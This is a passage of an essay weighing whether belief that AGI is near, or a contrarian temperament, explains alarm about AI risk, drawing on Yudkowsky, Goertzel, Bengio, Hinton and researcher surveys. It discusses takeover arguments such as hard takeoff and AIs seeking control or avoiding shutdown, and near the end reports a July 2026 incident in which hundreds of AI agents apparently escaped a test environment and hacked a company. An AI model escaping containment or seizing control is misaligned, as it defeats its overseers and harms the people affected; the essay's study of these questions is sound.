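John Horgan, a science journalist who has called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, recalls in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken him for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil. Horgan came to see Yudkowsky as "no one's follower", a stubbornly original thinker whose writing has the arrogance of someone who taught himself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is more critical, and lists dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from each stage of Yudkowsky's career.

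These descriptions fit a contrarian temperament, but if they are accurate, he had that temperament both when he wanted to race towards superintelligence and when he wanted to stop. It therefore can't explain why he changed his mind, and neither can his belief that AGI was feasible, which also stayed the same. His temperament may still explain why he held each position so firmly and was willing to publish it.

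Yudkowsky's descriptions of himself are more mixed than Horgan's. He was nearly an atheist at eleven, but he says he questioned Judaism only once at home and once at school, and didn't try again after both attempts went badly. He also traces his early enthusiasm for AGI to a childhood love of technology. In 2001 he avoided saying that he wasn't ready to code, partly because he feared how others in his circle would react, but more because he still shared their prejudices on what was the most important question.

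Yudkowsky's decision in 2002 is better evidence of a contrarian temperament, because it partly meant disagreeing with his friends. In an essay on AI and global risk, he writes that discussing human-level AI openly is already daring among AI researchers, so they are tempted to congratulate themselves on going that far and stop before considering machines beyond the human level. Going further than colleagues will tolerate probably does take an unusual character. But Bostrom, who was in the same circle, had already doubted the link between intelligence and morality, so Yudkowsky wasn't entirely alone when he came to doubt it too.

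Yudkowsky credits his change of mind to perfectionism and a reluctance to mislead his funder. A cautious, conventional person could easily have both traits without being contrarian. His age may also explain the change. He was about 17 when he decided to create a superintelligence and about 23 when he decided to stop, and many people abandon a grand theory between those ages.

### What a single founder can show

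His case shows that someone who wants AGI and has staked a career on it can come to see it as dangerous, and that someone can take AGI seriously without promptly seeing the danger. Neither explanation depends on the extreme claim that such cases are impossible.

How far the case favours one explanation over the other depends on whether Yudkowsky had a contrarian temperament. With the invented alarm rates, his alarm favours Case A, where temperament affects only belief, if he was an ordinary person (20% against 2%). It favours Case B, where temperament affects who becomes alarmed, if he was a contrarian (60% against 20%). For somebody who is unsure and gives a probability *q* to his being a contrarian, the chance of his becoming alarmed in Case B is:

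0.6*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*)

This equals Case A's 20% when *q* is about 0.31. On these figures, Yudkowsky's story is evidence for the temperament explanation for anyone who thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he was a contrarian, although people usually cite it for the other side.

Even this gives the story too much weight. People tell it because Yudkowsky changed his mind, and a founder who set out to build AGI in 2000 and carried on would make a less memorable example. The many people who later came to share his alarm don't count as separate cases either. According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Metz, a journalist, was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community of people attuned to the dangers of AGI and had succeeded. Many of those people believed in AGI and worried about it because they had read him, so their alarm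 is weak evidence of what they would have concluded from the belief alone.

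## People who expected AGI soon and were not alarmed

The feasibility explanation requires that most people who took near-term AGI seriously became alarmed about it. Yudkowsky took six years to become alarmed, and many others never did. Some had apparently never asked what AGI might do to people. They count most against the explanation, because their belief didn't even lead them to notice a danger. Others had noticed the danger and knew the argument for it, but thought it unlikely. A few accepted the danger, and may have been quite alarmed, but set out to build AGI anyway.

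### Builders who hadn't asked

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, expected rapid progress. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither wrote much about danger in those years, although Wiener and Good had already published warnings. Both men held secure positions at leading universities and could have raised the subject with little risk, so fear of ridicule doesn't explain very well why they wrote so little about it. Perhaps they imagined a machine that would stop at the human level and do as people told it.

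In 2011, Jaan Tallinn suspected that many AI developers still hadn't thought about the problem of Friendly AI. That May he discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a paraphrased transcript. When Karnofsky asked what useful work the Institute had produced, Tallinn answered that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues", he said. He had programmed computers for most of his life, and the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. By the time of the call, he put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits.

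Tallinn's remark about developers is hedged and second-hand, and he didn't say how many of them expected AGI. This matters because a programmer who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to worry about it. Tallinn also mentioned one developer who clearly was aware of the risk. Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks and Tallinn were both successful engineers who took the argument seriously, but Tallinn, and perhaps Looks, did so only after somebody else had made it. This suggests that people didn't need to be very unusual to accept the argument, though they may have needed to be to think of it themselves.

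In Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Some of the others may have understood the idea without knowing its name, but the survey also found that the experts fell into two rough groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control.

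Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind the tool view to Tallinn in emails after their call. He imagined a program that takes in data and a possible action, predicts the outcome and prints it. It would work like Google Maps, which gives directions but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable. Somebody would only have to connect it to a trivial second program that repeatedly queried it for the message to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sent that message. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be "an enormously dangerous entity", but he was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world.

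Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought there might be no bomb, or one so different from what people imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky and Amodei had clearly noticed the possibility of a disaster, but they doubted whether anyone knew enough about it to help.

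### What people at the AGI conferences expected

In the early period, the obvious place to find believers in AGI, alarmed or not, was the annual AGI conference, which Ben Goertzel has organised since 2006. At AGI-09, held in Washington in March 2009, he and two colleagues questioned 21 participants. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven worked in academia, six of them as PhD students. Most of the others led research at small AI or technology organisations or worked for large companies, though one was a software patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

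These people did expect AGI fairly soon. Their median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for human, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Few academic AI researchers would have agreed. At a 2006 conference, a poll asked academic AI researchers, most of whom didn't work on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that 41% answered more than 50 years and another 41% answered never.

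The 2009 survey also asked participants to estimate the chance of an outcome negative to humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a company seeking profit. Their answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 participants put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Some were mainly worried about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full paper on the survey, appeared in a forecasting journal.

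Four out of 21 is 19%, but the sample is so small that even if the participants had been chosen at random from people who expected AGI, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to about 42%. The 60% threshold is also very high. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a bad outcome for humanity would have good reason to be alarmed, and the summary doesn't give the number of such people. On the other hand, a "negative" outcome could be much less bad than extinction.

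A second survey is more informative, although it had only two questions. After the AGI-11 conference in 2011, Goertzel and the film-maker James Barrat emailed the participants, and 60 of more than 200 replied. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030 and about 85% believed it would be beneficial for humankind. Even if the other 15% or so all expected AGI before 2030, at least about two-thirds of the people with the shortest timelines must have expected a good result.

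This is some of the best evidence from the early period against the claim that believing AGI was near was enough to alarm most people. It isn't conclusive, because someone who thinks AGI will probably be beneficial but sees a 10% chance that it kills everyone would count as an optimist on a yes-or-no question.

The participants were also not typical of people who expected AGI. Goertzel and colleagues thought that hope for a very good outcome was a core motive for much AGI research. If so, people who expected AGI and feared it had less reason to enter the field or attend its conferences, and would be under-represented in both surveys. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) found more mixed views among participants at a different conference, on machine intelligence. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. They often gave substantial probabilities to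 both very good and very bad outcomes, and the AI researchers answered much like the philosophers and other academics.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel is the best-documented calm believer because he knew the Singularity Institute from inside, was trying to build AGI himself and spent years explaining why he disagreed. In his 2010 essay for IEET, he granted that AGI might end the human race but rejected what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without a design that was provably safe, or something close to it, would be *highly likely* to do so. He said he had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together from things people in the Institute's circle had said:

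1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
3. Past a certain level, an AGI would probably improve its own intelligence so fast that people couldn't stop it (a "hard takeoff").
4. Unless the AGI started from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably produce something that didn't respect people's right to exist.

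Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible. He thought human values were robust, because they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about what would follow a takeoff from an AGI that seemed friendly but wasn't provably so. He thought the outcome would depend on details that people could learn only by experimenting with early systems.

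Someone can reject the Scary Idea on these grounds and still have a lot to worry about. To use invented figures, a person who sees a 40% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 30% chance of disaster if one happens, should put the chance of disaster by that route at 12%. That is far from "highly likely" but much more than most people would accept from a new technology. Goertzel gave no figures, so we can't tell from his arguments against near-certain doom how calm he should have been.

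He also doubted that anyone could build an AGI that was both provably safe and practical. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and he didn't think anyone could turn an everyday idea like "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power. On this view, waiting for a proof would mean never building AGI, and people would keep dying of diseases it could have cured. He told the critic who had compared his project to the Holocaust that people who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma".

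Goertzel instead proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics and thinking until a theory emerged. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He recognised that this would look reckless to anyone who accepted the Scary Idea, because an early system might take off before the theory was ready.

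### The replies

Readers of *Less Wrong* debated the essay in a thread named after it, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One commenter argued that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because an AGI that wiped out humanity would lose an endless series of mutually beneficial exchanges. Another asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He said none, because he couldn't have such exchanges with one. This answer weakened his argument, since a superintelligence might think the same of people.

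A related argument held that an AI might do better by trading with humans than by ignoring them, just as a country that is better at producing everything still gains by specialising and buying the rest. Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI could instead turn the humans into something more useful. If that took few resources, trading with them would be the worse choice.

These are good answers to anyone who thinks a superintelligence without human values would spare people out of self-interest. They are less effective against Goertzel, who mainly claimed that careful builders were unlikely to end up with such a machine.

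Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, debated that claim with Goertzel by email in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). They agreed that AGI was likely that century, that it could threaten human existence and that good results would require careful effort. Goertzel complained that the Institute still hadn't published a rigorous case for the Scary Idea. When he asked for one, people told him to study Yudkowsky's blog, where the arguments were supposedly scattered. Muehlhauser partly agreed, saying he had "the same complaint" and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a formal analysis of the singularity ten years earlier, before the philosopher David Chalmers did. He offered a new paper he had co-written, which Goertzel mostly agreed with because it claimed only that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence *could* destroy everything people value.

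The main disagreement was over how goals relate to intelligence. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel replied, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. For example, he thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would want to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

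Muehlhauser asked why a machine with that goal would ever give it up, given that keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it. Goertzel suspected that real minds can't run entirely on explicit goals, because that takes too much computation, so they may drift away from silly ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this drift. He also thought that describing a superintelligence in terms of goals and optimisation might be as inadequate as a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power". He had similarly claimed that a superintelligence would be unlikely to spend its existence calculating pi, and a reader objected that plenty of human mathematicians have happily devoted themselves to pi.

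Near the end of the dialogue, Goertzel remarked that on both sides "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". By his account, the Institute's people felt sure that AGI would kill everyone and he felt sure that his own project, raised properly, would turn out benevolent, but each side could argue only that its outcome was plausible. If he was right, the two sides had roughly the same arguments and differed in what they were inclined to believe before hearing them. Temperament could explain that difference, though the relevant trait would be hopefulness or dread rather than a taste for unpopular opinions.

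### His position in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel has kept most of this position. In the title of a May 2024 post, he called provably safe AGI "Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he again accepts that nobody can rule out extinction but denies that it is likely. He argues that builders will start from some version of human values rather than pick a mind at random, and that more intelligent kinds of animal tend to be more compassionate. Mammals, for example, show more warmth than reptiles. The comparison is loose, because nursing their young may explain mammals' warmth better than intelligence does. He favours decentralised AGI that thousands or millions of people help to develop and govern, because no single narrow goal would then dominate it.

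In 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who is much more pessimistic about AI. In the transcript Shapira published, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel expects human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within another six to twelve months. That would leave much less time to study the first human-level systems than his 2010 plan seemed to require. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said nobody could estimate it rationally and offered "π percent". He would speed up AI progress if he could, partly because he thinks his own project can reach AGI first.

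But he was more worried than that answer makes him sound. He thought the greatest danger would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when national leaders might each use an early AGI to dominate the others. He had worked out a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable AGI will probably stay compassionate if it starts out that way. But he hadn't been able to extend the argument to a system barely at the human level, or to convince himself that an AGI with bad values would become kind. His team's experimental agents, which can rewrite their own code, sometimes misunderstood instructions or disabled themselves, so the team now has an agent try out changes on a copy first.

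So whether Goertzel noticed AI risk depends on the definition. He did if the test is whether he spends working time on it, since he works on making AGI beneficial and in 2024 started a series of conferences on the subject. But he has never wanted to hold AGI back. He says he became somewhat convinced over his career that beneficial superintelligence might be the only way to stop humans from destroying themselves. Concern about human survival was a reason for him to want AGI, as it was for Good, Moravec and the young Yudkowsky.

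### Other calm believers, and some who built it anyway

Ray Kurzweil, like Goertzel, forecasts human-level AI by 2029. He answered Hawking's and Musk's warnings in a 2014 *Time* article, "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". He wrote that people had a moral imperative to realise AI's promise while controlling its peril, and took comfort from the guidelines biologists had drawn up for genetic engineering. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, says he has wanted since his teens to build a machine smarter than himself and then retire. He has argued in interviews that such machines would mostly be interested in each other, as people are, and would move into space, where most of the resources are.

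Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that AIs would inherit the world from humans and that people should prepare for this without fearing or resisting it. He doesn't regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1997. Belief in AGI leads to alarm only in people who object to what they expect it to do, and a few believers apparently have no strong objection.

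Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer for *Less Wrong* in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped found OpenAI.

### Forecasters who heard the arguments and stayed calm

If people who expected AGI soon were calm only because they were uninformed, explaining the arguments for AI risk should have alarmed them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study in which 22 concerned and sceptical people worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or on threats to human survival. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting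 tournaments.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed very little about how capable AI would become. Almost all the difference in their risk estimates came from what they thought would follow from powerful AI. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the sceptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. Dividing the second median by the first gives a crude estimate of the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

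Neither group moved much towards the other's view. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected even this to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore took the long-term risk seriously, but they expected the world to change more slowly and gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

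This study is strong evidence that informed people can believe powerful AI is coming and not expect a catastrophe this century, which is hard to reconcile with the feasibility explanation. It also counts against the idea, which Tallinn's remark might suggest, that calm believers only need to be told about the problem. The study can't show how many believers are calm, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. An 88% or 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 is also not quite the same as expecting AGI soon.

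### Were the calm believers less contrarian?

Goertzel was a calm believer and is plainly unconventional, which counts against the idea that a contrarian temperament turned belief into alarm. He told Muehlhauser that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real, and that he tended to follow his own path. In the debate with Shapira, he recalled being "sort of an anarcho-socialist" among right-wing libertarians on the extropians list, who annoyed him but gave him people to argue with. Sutton was not seeking approval when he told people to accept being replaced. John Clark, who came from the same mailing-list circle as Goertzel and Yudkowsky, agreed in 2025 with almost everything in Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky.

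Some of the people who were alarmed were quite conventional. Tallinn was a successful engineer and Looks worked for Google. These examples come from people who left a record, so we can't tell from them how often contrarians of either kind worried. The AGI conference surveys would be better evidence, but they didn't measure personality. Attending such a conference in 2009, when most academic AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away or impossible, probably took some indifference to professional opinion. If many participants were contrarians, most of those contrarians seem not to have been alarmed.

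Whether a view is contrarian depends on the group. Goertzel thought in 2010 that his plan of building early systems and learning from them was close to the common view among AI researchers and futurists generally. At AGI-11, a large majority were optimistic. Someone there who feared AGI was disagreeing with other people who believed in it, so their fear would be better evidence of a contrarian temperament than the same fear among Yudkowsky's readers, who by 2011 could find people who agreed with them on *Less Wrong*.

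## What happened when AGI came to seem near to mainstream researchers

The people at the early AGI conferences had chosen an unfashionable subject. Since about 2015, many machine-learning researchers with ordinary university and company careers have also come to think AGI might be possible soon, which allows a partial test of the two explanations. If believing AGI is near is usually enough to alarm people, alarm should have spread through the profession along with the belief. If alarm also requires a contrarian temperament, most researchers should have moved their forecasts earlier without becoming alarmed.

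### "Too far off"

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, entered AI research just as the field's prospects changed. Late in 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Hinton's group had just won a major image-recognition contest with one. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but in one afternoon he shortened his estimate to a couple of decades.

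Krueger was alarmed and decided to join a research group that worked on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). He already knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut off, but he wrote in *Facing AI extinction* that he had assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry.

His own reaction is what the feasibility explanation predicts, though he was already gloomy about technology. As a student he had feared that cheap, stupid algorithms would decide who got jobs and university places, and that competition would lead people to replace themselves with machines.

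When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013, he expected that his colleagues either had good reasons for their calm, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what people expected to happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. One of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, attributed the public worry to people reading too much science fiction. An argument on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

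By about 2016 the mockery had eased. A leading machine-learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety, and Bengio now thought the concern was valid but other problems were more pressing. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger remembers telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and describe their own work, and if he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. Researchers usually thought real AI was too far off to matter.

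That answer fits the feasibility explanation well, but it is also a convenient way to end an awkward conversation. Krueger's own view in 2023 was that the main reasons were "cultural and historical": after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant. Stuart Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, but Krueger recalls deep-learning researchers dismissing even him as a relic of an older school of AI.

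Krueger was trying to persuade these people, so he may remember their replies as weaker than they were. Still, his account suggests that most of them had not been thinking about AGI at all, and that few had believed it was near and calmly accepted it.

### Bengio accepted the argument four years before it alarmed him

Bengio later changed his mind and described the change in unusual detail. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls evaluating a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood its argument about AI systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions, and it made him more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course.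 Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning such systems still lacked, so he had some reason to think the remaining gap was small. His estimate for human-level AI became 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. (In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio gives his earlier range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% interval, but the change is much the same.)

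Bengio's case is closer to an experiment than anything in the early period. He heard the argument in 2019 and accepted it without alarm, then became alarmed four years later, after he came to expect AGI sooner. He describes a similar change in the FAQ. Responding to the objection that it is a waste of time to guard against a machine nobody understands yet, he says he "used to think exactly like this", when superhuman intelligence still seemed far in the future.

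Bengio changed his mind about more than the forecast. He also took up Hinton's point that computers can share what they learn enormously faster than people, who can speak at only about 39 bits per second. This implies that a machine with the principles of human intelligence would quickly exceed it. He also realised that somebody could cheaply retrain a harmless system for malicious ends or turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. By his account, he started reading more about AI safety after the forecast had begun to worry him, and he concluded, as he could have years earlier, that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

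The FAQ includes a formula that helps to separate the forecast from the other reasons. Bengio asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal;
- C: if so, someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
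- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives B a probability of 20%, and C and D 50% each. Raising P(A) from 5% to 50% takes the risk from 1.5% to 15%. If they then conclude from Hinton's point about digital minds that defences are only 25% likely to work, the risk rises to 22.5%. In this example the change in forecast accounts for most of the increase, and Bengio's chronology suggests that the same was true for him.

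He also gives a reason for his earlier resistance. People want to think their work is good, he writes, so it is human nature to brush aside the idea that it might be greatly destructive. In an interview with Time, he compared the experience to being told that you have been building a bomb. If he is right, researchers may have thought AGI was far off partly because they didn't want to face its implications. The feasibility explanation would then have cause and effect partly reversed.

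Bengio wrote both pieces in the summer of 2023, within months of the events, so they are more reliable than most such recollections. He was also more conventional than Yudkowsky. He had led a declaration on responsible AI and a working group of an international partnership of governments, and he said he would "really like to be convinced" that there was no need to worry.

### Hinton had defied his field for decades without worrying

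Hinton's change was more sudden. He left Google in early May 2023, in part because of his age, and began warning publicly about AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but obviously no longer thought so, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

Hinton had a new argument as well as this revised date. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives both reasons, the rapid progress of language models and the advantages digital minds gain from being copied. Hinton had always believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. But many copies of one digital model can each train on different data, calculate changes to their connection strengths, and then all adopt the average change. In CEOInterviews'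 *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he calls this something "much better than our brains". Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he was also struck that a model with far fewer connections than a brain could hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

Hinton's new argument was about how capable machines could become, and it convinced him that more was feasible, and sooner, than he had thought. His reasons for thinking a superhuman machine would be dangerous were mostly old, so he needed no new theory of danger once he believed such a machine could be built. He told an audience at Brown that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". In 1970, Good had already described a machine manipulating its operators.

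Hinton is a poor example of someone with an ordinary temperament, though. Most AI researchers thought his approach was nonsense when he began, he recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). His doctoral adviser told him to drop it before it ruined his career, according to the television interview that Marcus quotes in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*. Under the invented alarm rates, a contrarian's alarm is evidence for Case B, in which temperament turns belief into alarm.

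But Hinton's career also counts against the simplest version of the temperament explanation. For about fifty years he held an opinion that most experts rejected, and he wasn't worried about the danger of AI. Krueger remembers Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all playing it down in the mid-2010s. Their field had been the underdog and was just starting to succeed, so they had little wish to hear that its success might be bad news. If a contrarian temperament did help people notice AI risk, it seems to have done so only when they also believed AGI could be near.

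*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Hinton attributes the split between optimists and pessimists about AI to disposition and mood rather than technical disagreement, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". This is a different trait from contrarianism, and he may have been half joking. But the remark fits Goertzel's view that intuition comes before argument on both sides, and it would explain why two people with the same forecast might feel differently about it. It wouldn't explain why Hinton's view changed in 2023 unless his mood had also changed.

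Schneier on Security (2023), the site of the security expert Bruce Schneier, gave a less flattering explanation. It said Hinton and Bengio had argued for years with people who doubted that a computer could mimic the mind, and now seemed deeply invested in the idea that their creations had no limit. This might explain some overconfidence about progress. But both men were equally invested in neural networks in 2015, when they expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, so it can't easily explain why their views changed when they did.

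In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, up from his earlier 10%, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

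In interviews with the *Guardian* that autumn, Hinton denied predicting that AI will wipe people out. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he compared the risk to boarding a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would do. He doesn't consider himself a doomer, but Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that people might have been better off never developing AI. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he also warned of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

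He can now also cite actual incidents, which people who worried about AI in 2000 could not. One of his examples was the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. He said this "used to be the domain of science fiction".

### What thousands of researchers said

Hinton and Bengio are famous partly because they changed their minds, so their cases don't show how common such changes are. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is somewhat more demanding than AGI.

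| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

These figures seem to count against the idea that alarm follows belief in near-term AGI. Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the forecast hardly moved, but support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points. Over the following year, the forecast moved 13 years closer, and support rose by one point. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change.

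But the question about bad outcomes was not designed to detect this kind of alarm, since respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and judge its long-run effect on humanity. Someone who moved her forecast from 2090 to 2035 could become frightened for her children and still answer 5%, because a nearer date would make the danger more urgent without making AGI itself more dangerous.

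In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, but the median researcher already thought it had a 1 in 20 chance of turning out about as badly as possible. Krueger was meeting polite indifference at conferences that same year. So a good many of the people who told him they weren't really worried would probably have admitted, on an anonymous form, that the danger was real. They might have kept quiet because the danger was distant or because talking about it was embarrassing, but the survey doesn't show which.

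The support for safety research is harder to explain by a belief that AGI was feasible. Researchers may have supported it because the topic had become more familiar and respectable by 2022, or because they were thinking of more immediate problems, since a respondent can want more safety research without expecting AGI.

All these comparisons have other limits. Only about 15–20% of the people invited replied, and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the earlier ones. The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than when it asked about every *task*. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so it is hard to say whether a researcher "believes in near-term AGI". The 2023 survey also took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, so its figures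 don't reflect later progress.

Comparing yearly averages also tests the explanations only indirectly. A direct test would compare each respondent's forecast with the same person's estimate of the risk. Gates's interviews and the 2024 forecasting study come closest to this. Together they suggest that people are rarely alarmed unless they believe AGI is feasible, but that how alarmed believers are depends on other things.

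### Yann LeCun and the people worried about something else

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the obvious counterexample. He has agreed that human-level AI is coming, but in a public debate with Bengio about extinction he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." In 2023 the New Statesman wrote that he thought the fears were entirely unfounded. He has also said that AI could save humanity from extinction.

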